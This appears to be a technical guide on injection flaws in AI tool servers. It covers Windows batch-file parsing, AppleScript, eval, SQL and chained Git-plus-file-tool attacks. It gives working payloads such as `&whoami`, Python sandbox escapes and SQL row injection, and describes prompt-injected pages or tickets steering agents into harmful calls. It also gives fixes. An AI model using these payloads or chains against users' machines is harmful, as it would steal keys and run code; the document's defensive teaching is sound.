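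A program is also free to ignore the usual rules. null program's *The wild west of Windows command line parsing* (2022) notes that many runtimes do their own parsing and that the details are messier than they look. For example, the `grep` that comes with Git for Windows replaces an unquoted `*.md` with the names of matching files, because cmd.exe leaves wildcard expansion to programs. Python adds quotation marks only to elements that are empty or contain a space or tab, so it leaves `*.md` unquoted. If Ana searches for the text `*.md`, this `grep` may end up with file names instead of her pattern, even though her handler passed a correct list and used no shell.

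Such mismatches can turn one value into several arguments, but they don't by themselves start a second program. `&` and `^` are special only to cmd.exe. Microsoft's *If you're not using the command line interpreter* (2013) describes a customer who escaped an ampersand with a caret, as cmd.exe requires, and then passed the string directly to `CreateProcess`. The command had worked at a prompt but failed when run this way.

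### Batch files bring the shell back

A batch file is a text file of commands for cmd.exe, with a name that ends in `.bat` or `.cmd`. Windows can't run it without cmd.exe. Microsoft's documentation tells programmers to start cmd.exe themselves, but `CreateProcess` also accepts a batch file's name and then starts `cmd.exe /c` on its own, even if the programmer never asked for a shell. The language's library has by then joined the arguments for a program that follows the C runtime's rules, and cmd.exe has others:

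| Text | C runtime | cmd.exe |
|---|---|---|
| `\"` | A quotation mark within the value | A backslash, then a mark that opens or closes quotation |
| `&`, `<`, `>` and vertical bar | Ordinary characters | Outside quotation marks, they separate commands or redirect data |
| `^` | An ordinary character | Outside quotation marks, it makes the next character literal |
| `%NAME%` | Ordinary text | The value of the variable `NAME`, even inside quotation marks |

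Suppose Ana also has a tool server written in JavaScript, with a tool `package_info(name)` that looks up a software package using npm, the package manager for JavaScript. On Windows, npm starts from a batch file, `npm.cmd`. The handler does not use a shell:

```js
spawn("npm.cmd", ["view", name])
```

If the model sends `"&whoami` as the name, a version of Node.js from before April 2024 builds this string:

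```text
npm.cmd view "\"&whoami"
```

An ordinary program would recover the value exactly. cmd.exe reads the end of the string as follows:

1. The first quotation mark opens a quoted part.
2. The backslash is an ordinary character.
3. The second quotation mark, which came from the value, closes the quoted part.
4. The ampersand is now outside quotation marks, so it ends the first command.
5. `whoami` is the second command, and it prints the name of the current user. The last quotation mark opens an empty quoted part and has no effect.

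In Python, the attacker doesn't need a quotation mark. `&whoami` contains no space, so Python adds it to the command line unquoted, and cmd.exe treats the ampersand as a command separator. A 2018 Python bug report showed this by passing the elements `foo`, `&&`, `echo` and `%PROGRAMFILES%` to an `.exe` and a batch file. The `.exe` received all four as text, but the batch file received only `foo`, and cmd.exe then ran `echo`, which printed `C:\Program Files`.

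Percent signs are harder to handle than ampersands, because quotation marks don't stop cmd.exe from replacing variables. If `name` is `%GITHUB_TOKEN%` and the server's environment contains that variable, npm receives the token and may well send it to the package registry as the name to look up. Attackers can also use variables to get a quotation mark past a filter. cmd.exe has a built-in variable that holds its own command line, and an attacker can supply an expression that extracts one quotation mark from it. The server finds no quotation mark when it checks the value, because cmd.exe only replaces the expression with one later, just before it looks for commands.

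### The disclosures of April 2024

*BatBadBut* (RyotaK, 2024) brought this behaviour to wide attention on 9 April 2024. RyotaK, a security engineer at Flatt Security, had reported it to the maintainers of several programming languages, and those affected published advisories at about the same time. He chose the name because the flaw concerns batch files and is "bad, but not the worst". The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-24576 for Rust and CVE-2024-27980 for Node.js.

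This behaviour was known by 2011, when Microsoft's article showed how to inject `&whoami` through a quotation mark in the same way. In reply to the 2018 bug report, eryksun (2018) explained that `CreateProcess` puts `cmd.exe /c` in front of a batch file's command line, and that Python could do little except document that this was as risky as `shell=True`. But many libraries guaranteed that a list of arguments would never reach a shell, so programmers who relied on that guarantee had no reason to check for this risk.

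The maintainers responded quite differently:

| Language | When code passes an argument list to a batch file | Maintainers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rust, since 1.77.2 | The library escapes the arguments, and returns an error if it can't do so safely | The library promises that arguments arrive unchanged |
| Node.js, since April 2024 | `spawn` fails with the error `EINVAL` unless the code sets the `shell` option | Safe escaping is sometimes impossible |
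| Python | The batch file runs, with no escaping for cmd.exe | The behaviour belongs to Windows, and Python can't reliably detect it |

Rust's library already recognised batch files and escaped their arguments, but not thoroughly enough. Albini (2024), in *CVE-2024-24576*, explains that the developers found no escaping method that was correct for every argument, so the library now refuses some arguments. Node.js refuses all batch files. Gonzaga (2024), in *Wednesday, April 10, 2024 Security Releases*, warned users that this would break existing programs. According to a comment in the code for the fix on GitHub, it is "sometimes impossible to escape arguments unambiguously".

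The first fixes in Rust and Node.js both had gaps. Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name, so adding one to the end of a batch file's name got past Rust's check. Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) rates this gap as low severity because an application would rarely use such a name. Tenable's *CVE-2024-27980* describes a similar gap in Node.js's first fix, which did not cover every form of batch file extension.

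Python's security team responded to the problem by changing only the documentation. zooba, in *[doc] subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*, reports the team's view that untrusted arguments are safe as long as the developer controls which program runs. That holds if the developer knows that the program isn't a batch file. In `package_info`, however, the developer chose `npm.cmd`, which is a batch file, so the model can inject a command even though it supplies only the argument. zooba (2024) also contrasts Python with Rust, which already checked for batch files and so had an existing check to repair.

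Python's current advice on `shell=True` is contradictory and could mislead a developer. It says that programs using `shell=True` must do their own quoting, but then suggests `shell=True` for batch files with untrusted arguments so that Python can escape special characters. The first statement is the safer guide, because on Windows, Python's code for `shell=True` has long just put the finished command line in quotation marks after `cmd.exe /c`, without escaping anything inside it.

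RyotaK listed patches for Haskell and PHP and new documentation for Go, Erlang and Ruby, while Java's maintainers declined to make a fix. A Go program can be at risk even if its code never mentions a batch file, because Go looks for commands under every extension that Windows treats as executable, including `.bat` and `.cmd`. For example, `exec.Command("test", input)` may find `test.bat`.

The disclosures came with very high severity scores, but RyotaK asked developers not to apply those scores to their own programs, because assessors following the scoring guide assume the worst plausible use of a library. An application isn't exposed if it never starts a batch file or never passes outside values to one. Tool servers often start batch files and pass outside values to them.

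### `npm`, `npx` and `shell: true`

Many developer commands are batch files on Windows, including `npm` and `npx`, which runs a program from a package and downloads it if necessary. npm also creates a batch file, ending in `.cmd`, for each command that an installed JavaScript package provides, such as the code checker `eslint` or the TypeScript compiler `tsc`. Microsoft's and Google's command-line programs for their cloud services, `az` and `gcloud`, also have `.cmd` files.

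A developer who writes `package_info` on a Mac might start with `spawn("npm", ["view", name])`, which works there and uses no shell. On Windows, Node.js finds no `npm.exe` and reports that the program doesn't exist. The developer changes the name to `npm.cmd` and gets `EINVAL`. The usual next attempt does work:

```js
spawn("npm", ["view", name], { shell: true })
```

With this option, Node.js doesn't escape the elements, so for the name `left-pad&whoami`, cmd.exe runs `npm view left-pad` and then `whoami`. The developer set the option to make the tool work on Windows, but it also allows command injection on Linux and macOS, where the value `left-pad; id` now runs `id`.

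Node.js has since deprecated this combination in the documentation of versions 22.15 and 23.11, and Node.js 24 prints a warning when a program uses it. Some developers have silenced the warning without removing the danger. GitLab's *Embed arguments in command string when shell is true* describes a project that joined the arguments with spaces itself and passed the result as one command. The shell still receives the same line, but Node.js no longer receives a separate list of arguments, so it prints no warning.

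The current documentation from Node.js gives three ways to run a batch file: `spawn` with the `shell` option, which it doesn't recommend; `exec`; or `spawn` with cmd.exe as the program and the batch file as an argument. All three use cmd.exe, so none of them is safe with a value from a model. The last may look the safest because it has a list and no `shell` option:

```js
spawn("cmd.exe", ["/c", "npm.cmd", "view", name])
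```

Node.js checks only whether the program it starts is a batch file. Here that program is `cmd.exe`, so Node.js builds the string by the C runtime's rules, and `"&whoami` still runs `whoami` as it did before the fix.

Python developers can also end up running a batch file through `cmd.exe`. `subprocess.run(["npm", "view", name])` fails on Windows because `CreateProcess` looks only for `npm.exe`. A common fix is to use `shutil.which("npm")`, which returns the full path of `npm.cmd`. The call then succeeds, and a reviewer who searches the code for `shell=True` finds nothing.

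### Windows flaws in agent tools

On Windows, magento2-dev-mcp, a server for developers of Magento online shops, escapes values for the wrong shell. In *How to Check Your MCP Server for CVE-2026-5603's Vulnerability Pattern*, Armor1 counts 16 tools that put parameters into shell commands between single quotation marks. This works in a POSIX shell, but cmd.exe treats single quotation marks as ordinary characters. If the value is `x&whoami&`, the line contains `'x&whoami&'`, and cmd.exe runs a command that ends in `'x`, then runs `whoami`, and then fails to find a program called `'`. Farris had reported the same weakness in Python's `shlex.quote` six years earlier.

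Armor1, which sells scans of MCP servers, calls the flaw critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5603* (2026) rates it as medium, at 4.8 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, and doesn't restrict it to Windows, so users on other systems should update too. Armor1 recommends `execFile("magerun2", [userQuery])` and considers it safe on both Linux and Windows. On Windows, it is safe only if `magerun2` is an `.exe`. If it is a batch file, Node.js will refuse to start it, and the developer may well add `shell: true`, which would make command injection possible again.

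Windows CLI MCP Server is meant for secure command-line work on Windows, according to releasealert.dev's *simon-ami/win-cli-mcp-server*, so it runs commands by design. But its method `resolveCommandPath` used a string from outside in a system call without validating it. Judging by its name, this method only finds where a program is stored, so an injected command could run while the server is still locating the requested program. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU116604 Command Injection in Windows CLI MCP Server* (2025) rates the risk as high.

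In two other cases, the dangerous value came from outside the model. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, can also install a server in the editor Cursor. Vulners' *CVE-2025-62801* reports that versions before 2.13.0 handled the server's name unsafely during this step on Windows, so an attacker had to influence the name of a server that the user was installing. The better-known CVE-2025-6514 affected mcp-remote, which connects local clients to remote servers. A malicious remote server could send mcp-remote a crafted login address. On Windows, that address reached PowerShell, Microsoft's newer shell, when mcp-remote tried to open it in a browser. Even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have prevented either attack.

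### Keeping cmd.exe out

The most reliable remedy is for the handler to start an `.exe` directly, if the command has one, using its full path, including the extension. The extension prevents a language such as Go from choosing a batch file of the same name. The folder matters because `CreateProcess` may look in the working directory before the usual places, and an agent's working directory is often a project that a stranger wrote. Before version 3.12, Python could start a planted `cmd.exe` from that directory when a program used `shell=True`.

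If the command is a script behind a batch file, the handler can start the script with its interpreter. npm is a JavaScript program, and in a standard Windows installation it lies in a folder next to `node.exe`:

```js
const node = process.execPath;
const npm = path.join(path.dirname(node),
                      "node_modules", "npm", "bin", "npm-cli.js");
execFile(node, [npm, "view", name]);
```

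`process.execPath` is the path of the `node.exe` running the server. `node.exe` follows the C runtime's rules, so the value `"&whoami` arrives intact and npm rejects it as a package name. A value such as `--version` can still act as an option, as it can on any system. *avoid spawn with shell*, a change to the JavaScript library graphql-js, also removed the shell from the project's own scripts and kept them working on Windows, although only trusted values had ever reached the shell.

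`npx` needs more care because it may use its own shell to start the program it finds. If the package is already installed, the handler can run its script with `node.exe` instead. If the model chooses the package, escaping gives little protection, because an attacker can publish a package and have `npx` download and run it.

Some commands exist only as batch files. The handler can then refuse every value outside a narrow set of characters. For package names, this test is enough:

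```js
/^(@[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*\/)?[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*$/.test(name)
```

The test accepts `left-pad` and `@types/node`, and refuses quotation marks, ampersands, carets, percent signs, spaces and a leading hyphen. It also refuses a few old packages with capital letters in their names. The method suits package names, version numbers and other identifiers, but not free text such as Ana's searches, which can legitimately include "R&D" or "100%". For free text, the handler has to avoid cmd.exe altogether.

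Escaping for cmd.exe is possible in principle. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, recommended it in April 2024 to developers whose language had no fix, in a notice that Coopersmith (2024) forwarded to a security mailing list. RyotaK's procedure has five steps for each argument. One step inserts an expression after every percent sign that expands to nothing, so that cmd.exe treats the sign as an ordinary character instead of replacing a variable. The procedure also depends on two cmd.exe settings, and RyotaK wrote that he wasn't sure it was the best method. Microsoft's 2011 article recommends a simpler method, which is to put a caret before every special character. This fails with `npm.cmd`, because the batch file passes its arguments to `node.exe` in another command line, which cmd.exe also reads. The first reading removes the carets, so on the second cmd.exe treats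 an ampersand as a command separator.

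## Which other interpreters on the machine read tool arguments?

Command injection is one case of a more general problem. Whenever a program builds text for an interpreter to run, a value pasted into that text can become code. The text may be bash or PowerShell, but also AppleScript, Python, JavaScript or SQL, and even a Git setting can hold a command that Git runs later. A handler can therefore have this flaw without starting a shell. The general remedy is to write the code in advance and pass the value to the interpreter separately, though the way to do this differs between interpreters.

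### AppleScript in Claude's desktop extensions

AppleScript is a language in which one macOS program can control another. Koi Security's *PromptJacking* reported in November 2025 that three of Anthropic's extensions for Claude Desktop pasted tool arguments into AppleScript without escaping them. The extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for installation with one click, controlled Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, and had more than 350,000 downloads between them. To open a web page, the Chrome extension filled in this template:

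```applescript
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "${url}"
```

Suppose the model sends this value as `url`:

```text
https://example.com/" & do shell script "id" & "
```

AppleScript then receives this line:

```applescript
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "https://example.com/" & do shell script "id" & ""
```

The first quotation mark in the value closes the string. In AppleScript, `&` joins pieces of text, so the interpreter evaluates the second piece before Chrome can open anything. That piece calls `do shell script`, which passes text to `/bin/sh` and returns the output, so a tool for opening web pages runs a program. Starting `osascript`, the program that runs AppleScript, with an argument list would not have prevented this, because the dangerous text is inside the script.

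Like other local servers, the extensions run with the user's permissions, although Koi Security describes them as having full system permissions. macOS asks for a password before `do shell script` runs anything as administrator. In Koi Security's scenario, the value comes from a web page that Claude reads while answering an ordinary question. The attacker's web server can recognise a request from Claude and send it a different page, so a user who opens the same address in a browser may see nothing suspicious.

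Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 out of 10 and took eight weeks to release the full fix, version 0.1.9, which escapes the values. Escaping is easier here than in a shell's double quotes, because only the quotation mark and the backslash are special inside an AppleScript string. The order matters, because code that first turns `"` into `\"` and then doubles every backslash produces `\\"`, which closes the string.

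A script can avoid escaping by taking the value as a parameter:

```js
const script = `on run argv
  tell application "Google Chrome" to open location (item 1 of argv)
end run`;
execFile("osascript", ["-e", script, url]);
```

The script is now the same on every call, and AppleScript treats `item 1 of argv` as text whatever it contains. The handler should first check that `url` begins with `http://` or `https://`, since `osascript` could read a value with a leading hyphen as an option. If a script has to put a value in a shell command, AppleScript's `quoted form of` escapes it for the shell.

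### Calculators that run Python

Many languages let a running program execute text as code. Python's `eval` computes a single expression and returns the result, and `exec` runs whole statements. JavaScript has `eval` and `new Function()`, which turns text into a function. Guo and colleagues found such calls in 1,482 of 8,060 MCP servers, although a call is harmless if no outside value reaches it.

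`eval` is tempting for a calculator because Python already knows arithmetic:

```python
def calculate(expression):
    return str(eval(expression))
```

For `2 + 3 * 4`, the tool returns 14. For the next value, it returns the output of `id`:

```python
__import__("os").popen("id").read()
```

MITRE's *MCP Calculate Server* (2026) records this flaw in a published calculator, which used `eval` on expressions without adequate checks until version 0.1.1. The record is titled "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution), but the mistake is in the handler and would be the same if the expression came from a web form.

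Severity scores for such flaws vary widely. The calculator scored 9.8 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1. Under CVSS 4.0, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2008* (2026) gives 5.3 to fermat-mcp, whose charting tool evaluates equations. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1977* (2026) gives 2.1 to mcp-vegalite-server, which passes a chart specification to `eval`. These last two scores both use CVSS 4.0, so the scoring version can't explain the difference between them.

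The call to `eval` may also be inside a library. qwed-mcp, a server that checks calculations, passed expressions to `parse_expr` from the algebra library SymPy. Despite its name, `parse_expr` calls `eval` with Python's built-in functions available, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55546 Detail*. The server didn't offer its own affected function as a tool by default, so the danger was to other programs that called that function with outside values.

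### Why `eval` without built-ins is still unsafe

`eval`'s optional second argument determines which names the expression can use. An empty dictionary, `{}`, hides `os` and any other modules that the handler has imported. But Python adds its built-in functions to that dictionary unless the programmer supplies a replacement, so `__import__("os")` still works. The usual next step is `eval(expression, {"__builtins__": {}})`, which makes `__import__` an unknown name.

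This fails because an expression can reach Python's objects without using any names from that dictionary. Batchelder (2012), in *Eval really is dangerous*, starts from an empty tuple, a list-like value that anyone can write as `()`. Batchelder (2013), in *Finding Python 3 builtins*, adds a way back to the built-in functions, which a reader had pointed out to him:

| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
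| `()` | An empty tuple |
| `().__class__` | The class `tuple` |
| `().__class__.__base__` | The class `object`, from which all others descend |
| `().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()` | A list of loaded classes, including one called `Sized` |
| `.__len__.__globals__["__builtins__"]`, applied to `Sized` | The built-in functions, including `__import__` |

Each function written in Python keeps a reference to the names in the module that defines it, including the built-ins. Restricting the built-ins available to an expression therefore does not restrict the functions that the expression can find. When someone reported this as a security hole, Heimes (2020) replied in *security hole in eval()* that `eval` was never guaranteed to keep the built-ins out of reach.

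fermat-mcp shows that programmers still rely on this protection. Its developer had limited the names available to `eval`, but Lexpl0it (2026), in *GitHub fermat-mcp master Code Injection*, reports that several bypasses still allowed arbitrary code to run. Searching the value for dangerous words is no more reliable. Batchelder wondered whether refusing double underscores might be enough, and a reader answered that an expression can assemble them from two halves if `eval` itself is still available. In JavaScript, some developers turn to Node.js's `vm` module, which runs code with a separate set of global names, but its documentation warns that the module is not a security mechanism.

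### Evaluating an expression without running it

A safer calculator parses the expression and accepts only the parts it needs:

```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def value(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.USub):
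        return -value(node.operand)
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        return OPS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
    raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")

def calculate(expression):
    if len(expression) > 200:
        raise ValueError("expression is too long")
    return str(value(ast.parse(expression, mode="eval").body))
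```

`ast.parse` turns the text into a tree without running it, and `value` computes the result from the tree. `().__class__` produces a tree containing an attribute lookup, which `value` rejects because it doesn't support them. A developer who wants square roots can add that one function by name. Powers are left out because `9**9**9**9` would use up the machine's memory. The length limit guards against deeply nested brackets, which can exhaust the parser.

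Parsing an argument protects the handler only if the handler doesn't turn the result back into code. The JavaScript library math-codegen parses mathematical expressions and then generates JavaScript functions from them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-p6x5-p4xf-cc4r* (2026), the library copied the contents of text strings unchanged into the body of `new Function()`, so a string in the expression could close its quotation early and have the rest treated as JavaScript.

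People often recommend Python's `ast.literal_eval` as a replacement for `eval`. It reads numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries but doesn't do arithmetic, so it rejects `2 + 3`. It suits structured data, though an ordinary JSON parser can read data that is already JSON, such as a Vega-Lite chart specification.

GitLab also describes a flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents. Its `pandas_eval` tool runs expressions on a table of data, and a prompt could make it run the command `ls`. If users only need to select rows, the tool can instead take a column, a comparison and a value as separate arguments. The handler checks that the column exists, looks up the comparison in a fixed list and applies it to the value, so it doesn't need to evaluate an expression.

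### SQL in local database servers

Databases also interpret text queries, and Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* found that Anthropic's reference server for SQLite databases put unchecked input into its SQL. People had copied the server's code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. Trend Micro reported the flaw that June, but Anthropic considered it out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration.

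Trend Micro's example is a company whose customers send in support tickets. New tickets are "pending" until a check for injected prompts, and an agent that can send email works through the "open" ones. A handler that stores new tickets might contain this line:

```python
db.execute(f"INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES ('{body}', 'pending')")
```

If a customer writes `Printer broken', 'open'), ('x`, SQLite receives this statement:

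```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES ('Printer broken', 'open'), ('x', 'pending')
```

Through SQL injection, the customer's message makes the statement add two tickets. The first ticket is already marked open, so it skips the check. In Trend Micro's example, that ticket contains a prompt injection that makes an agent with greater access email customer data to the attacker.

The safe form is a parameterised query, with a placeholder for the value:

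```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES (?, 'pending')", (body,))
```

SQLite compiles the statement, which inserts one row with the status `pending`, before it fills in the value for the question mark. A quotation mark in the value is therefore just another character and can't change what the statement does. A placeholder can't stand for the name of a table or column, so if the model chooses one, the handler has to look it up in a list of permitted names. The stored ticket can still contain instructions that mislead a model, so the check on pending tickets is still necessary.

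Trend Micro's suggested repair misses the main problem. It adds placeholders, but still takes the query itself from the model:

```python
sql, params = arguments["query"], tuple(arguments.get("params", []))
```

Placeholders can't restrict a tool that is meant to run whole SQL queries, because an attacker who can influence the whole query doesn't need to break out of a value. The repair also rejects queries that contain a semicolon, but the two-ticket statement above has none. The developer can replace the tool with narrower ones that have fixed queries, or limit what the database connection is allowed to do.

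The database's own permissions have to enforce that limit. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, a larger database system, was supposed to allow only reading, but Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes an SQL injection that got past the restriction and could run any statement. A `COMMIT` inside a query can end a read-only transaction and remove its protection, whereas a database account with permission only to read certain tables is still restricted afterward. Users were still downloading the PostgreSQL server's package 21,000 times a week after Anthropic had deprecated it.

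A login requirement doesn't stop an injected argument either, because the user's own agent is logged in. Akamai reports that StarTree added optional authentication to its server for the database Apache Pinot while an SQL injection flaw remained in the code.

### When a query can reach files and programs

Some databases can do much more than change their own tables:

| Database | What a query can do | Restriction |
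|---|---|---|
| SQLite, as a library | `ATTACH` opens another database file, or creates one | None by default |
| SQLite, as a library | `load_extension` loads compiled code and runs it | Off by default in Python |
| The command-line program `sqlite3` | `.shell` runs a shell command, and `writefile` writes a file | Both blocked by the option `-safe` |
| PostgreSQL | `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` runs a shell command | Needs a superuser or a special role |
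| DuckDB, a database for data analysis | `read_text` returns the contents of a file | Developers can switch off external access |

A handler that starts `sqlite3` as a separate program therefore exposes more than a handler that uses the SQLite library. With PostgreSQL, the command runs on the database server's machine, under the server's operating system account. A developer may run the database on the same computer as the tool server, and may well connect as superuser because the installation comes with that account.

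For SQLite, Python can open a file as read-only by adding `?mode=ro` to its address. A query could still attach and read another database, such as a browser's history, so the handler should also set the number of attached databases to zero:

```python
db = sqlite3.connect("file:notes.db?mode=ro", uri=True)
db.setlimit(sqlite3.SQLITE_LIMIT_ATTACHED, 0)
```

### Tools that are meant to run code

Some tools have to accept code, because a data analyst may want the model to write and run a complete script. MCP Data Science Server has a tool for this, `run_script`, which passes the script to a function called `safe_eval`. Running scripts is the tool's purpose, but Debian's *CVE-2025-63603* treats this as command injection because `safe_eval` calls `exec` without restricting the built-ins. Restricting them wouldn't have contained a hostile script. The function's name is a more serious mistake than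 the missing restriction, because it suggests a protection that Python doesn't have.

The developer can control where the code runs. A container or virtual machine can hold only the data for the task, exclude the user's other files and access keys, block network access, and limit time and memory. Few developers seem to choose this. Only two of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues classified moved the tool into an isolated environment. Developers also cannot assume that the host provides isolation. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* reports a warning from the security company LayerX that Claude Desktop's extensions run without a sandbox, and that text in a calendar event could lead to code running on the user's machine.

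Isolation doesn't protect the data the user gives to the script. If a container holds a confidential spreadsheet and can reach the internet, an injected script can upload the spreadsheet without escaping the container.

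## Why can one bad argument hand over the whole computer?

When the stranger's search pattern made Ana's server run `id`, the output began with `uid=1000(ana)`. Each program inherited its user identity from the one that started it, so the host, the server, the shell and `id` all ran as `ana`. The server's host privileges are the rights that come with this identity. The operating system can't distinguish a command that Ana typed from one that a README's author hid in a search term.

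### What an injected command can reach

An injected command needs no further flaw to use anything in this table:

| What it finds | Usual place on Linux or macOS | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Login keys | `~/.ssh` | Access to other machines and code repositories |
| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws`, `~/.config/gcloud` | Ana's rights in her employer's cloud account |
| Browser data | The browser's profile folder | Her history, and sometimes her logged-in sessions |
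| Source code | Her project folders | A copy, and the chance to change the original |
| Keys for other services | The server's environment, configuration files | Ana's rights in those services |
| Startup files | `~/.bashrc`, `~/Library/LaunchAgents` | Commands that run again later |

Some of these have their own protection. A passphrase makes a stolen login key much less useful. Browsers usually encrypt cookies and saved passwords, though a program running as the same user can often get the decryption key. macOS requires the user's permission before an application can read folders such as Documents, but it generally treats a server as part of the application that launched it, so permission Ana gave the host can also cover the server.

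The command also has Ana's network access, so it can upload what it finds or contact services that accept connections only from her own machine or her employer's network.

Without administrator rights, the command can't read other users' private files, replace system programs, edit `/etc/sudoers`, install a driver or add a service that starts for everyone. On a laptop with one user, these limits protect the operating system more than they protect Ana. She could reinstall the system in an afternoon, but an attacker would still have any key they had copied.

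The limits are also weaker on some machines. Some accounts can use `sudo`, the program that runs a command as administrator, without a password. On Linux, members of the `docker` group can start a container with access to the entire disk, which amounts to administrator rights. Even without such access, an attacker who changes a startup file can intercept what Ana later types in her terminal, including her administrator password.

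### How a written file becomes running code

A tool that only writes files can give an attacker the same access, because other programs later run commands they find in certain files:

| File | Program that acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.bashrc` | bash | When Ana opens a terminal |
| A `.plist` file in `~/Library/LaunchAgents` | The macOS service that starts background programs | When she logs in |
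| `package.json` in a project | npm | When someone installs or tests the project |
| `.git/config` in a repository | Git | During some Git operations |
| An MCP client's configuration | The client | When it starts its servers |

The attacker has to choose where the file goes and control enough of its contents. An attacker could use the `git_diff` flaw, CVE-2025-68144, to empty `.bashrc`, but could not easily fill it with chosen commands. None of the files in the table needs execute permission, the setting that lets Unix systems run a file as a program, because another program reads them as text.

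Beber demonstrated the macOS case with the link flaw in the Filesystem MCP Server, CVE-2025-53109. He pointed a symbolic link at a file in his own `~/Library/LaunchAgents` folder and had Claude write through it. The new file was a Launch Agent, which specifies a program for macOS to start and when to start it. At the next login, macOS read the file and opened Calculator, and it would have started a harmful program the same way.

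Calculator ran with the permissions of the user who logged in, perhaps long after the conversation with Claude had ended. A user asked to approve the tool call would have seen a request to write a file, with no sign that a program would start later. Recent versions of macOS do notify users about new background items, so an attentive user might notice.

Writing to the folder that Beber used doesn't require administrator rights, because the folder belongs to the user. The similarly named `/Library/LaunchAgents` applies to every user, and the server can write to it only if it runs as administrator. Beber also lists other ways to turn a written file into running code, through scheduled tasks or through settings that make programs load an extra code library.

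### Two missing checks in mcp-server-git

The remaining flaws in Anthropic's Git server, mcp-server-git, show how an attacker can get from a path to a running program by combining two tools. A user can start this server with the option `--repository` and a folder, which is supposed to limit it to that repository. Each tool call also contains an argument called `repo_path`. Cyata reproduces the code that handled it, shortened here:

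```python
repo_path = Path(arguments["repo_path"])
if name == GitTools.INIT:
    ...
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)
```

In CVE-2025-68145, the code opens whatever path the message contains without comparing it with the folder the user configured. If Ana had limited the server to `/home/ana/garden`, a call with `/home/ana/payroll` would still have opened her payroll repository. The attacker doesn't need `..`, a link or a similar folder name to get outside the configured folder.

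According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fix resolves both paths, follows any links and checks that the requested path is inside the permitted one. GCVE lists 2025.12.17 as the first safe version, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer choice.

By itself, this flaw reaches only folders that are already Git repositories. Another flaw, CVE-2025-68143, removed that restriction because the `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, accepted any folder the server process could reach, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). After `git_init` runs on `/home/ana/.ssh`, that folder becomes a repository and the server's other tools work there. Git has to start tracking a file before it shows the contents, but the server has a tool for that too.

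Ana's keys would then be in the model's context. Cyata points out that the flaws don't send the keys any further, so an attacker would need another tool, such as one that fetches web addresses, to get them off the machine.

Cyata also found a way to delete files. When a user switches branches, Git removes tracked files that the new branch doesn't contain. An attacker could therefore create a repository in `.ssh`, commit `authorized_keys` on a second branch and switch back to the first. That file lists the keys that can be used to log in to the machine, so deleting it could lock the owner out. A copy remains in the `.git` folder, so someone who knows where to look can restore the file.

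Anthropic removed the `git_init` tool because the server is meant only for existing repositories, according to OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations*.

### Adding a tool that writes files

With these two flaws alone, an attacker could expose and remove files but could not start a program. Cyata was able to start one by adding a tool that writes text files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server or the file-writing tool built into an editor like Cursor.

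The researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as before a commit. Hooks didn't work because they need execute permission, and neither kind of file tool set that permission.

Git filters don't have that requirement. A filter is a command that Git passes a file's contents through. A clean filter runs when someone stages a file for the next commit, and a smudge filter runs when Git writes a file back into the working folder. Git LFS, a widely used extension for large files, relies on both. The command is a line of text in `.git/config`, and Git runs it in a shell. A second text file, `.gitattributes`, determines which files the filter applies to.

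Cyata's attack therefore alternates between the two servers:

| Tool server | What happens | How the step looks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Git | `git_init` turns a writable folder into a repository | Someone created an empty repository |
| File tool | It writes the filter's settings, a script and an ordinary file | Text files appeared in a permitted folder |
| Git | `git_add` stages the ordinary file, and Git runs the filter | Someone staged a file |

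The attack works because Git runs commands from a configuration file that the Filesystem server is allowed to write. It needs no flaw in the Filesystem server. Someone reviewing each server separately could miss the attack, because the Git server has no tool for writing chosen text into that file, and the Filesystem server starts no programs and, in this attack, never leaves its permitted folder.

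Removing `git_init` therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. If the file tool can write to an existing repository that the Git server may use, it can add a filter to that repository's configuration instead. Cyata advises users to check which servers they run together, and mentions that some ways of writing such files have since become more restricted.

Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, told The Hacker News that the flaws "work out of the box". That is true of opening other repositories and overwriting files, which need only the Git server. Running code also requires a second tool, although Cyata believes most setups had one.

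### Root inside bytebot's container

An attacker can exploit the flaw in the desktop agent bytebot through a single tool. Sun and colleagues found that bytebot's file-writing tool, `computer_write_file`, pastes the path into shell commands that begin with `sudo`.

Suppose the path is `notes.txt"; id #`. The handler's `sudo` applies only to the command before the semicolon, so `id` runs as the server's ordinary user. If the value contains `sudo id` instead, `id` runs as root, because the desktop's user can use `sudo` without a password, as Bytebot's *Desktop Environment* states. An attacker who could inject any command here would have root access even if the handler didn't use `sudo`.

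According to Bytebot's documentation, there is "No Risk to Host" because everything happens inside the container. If the container works as described, the attacker can't read `/home/ana/.ssh` on Ana's disk, and she can delete the container and start a new one within seconds. The same flaw in `search_text` would be much worse for her laptop.

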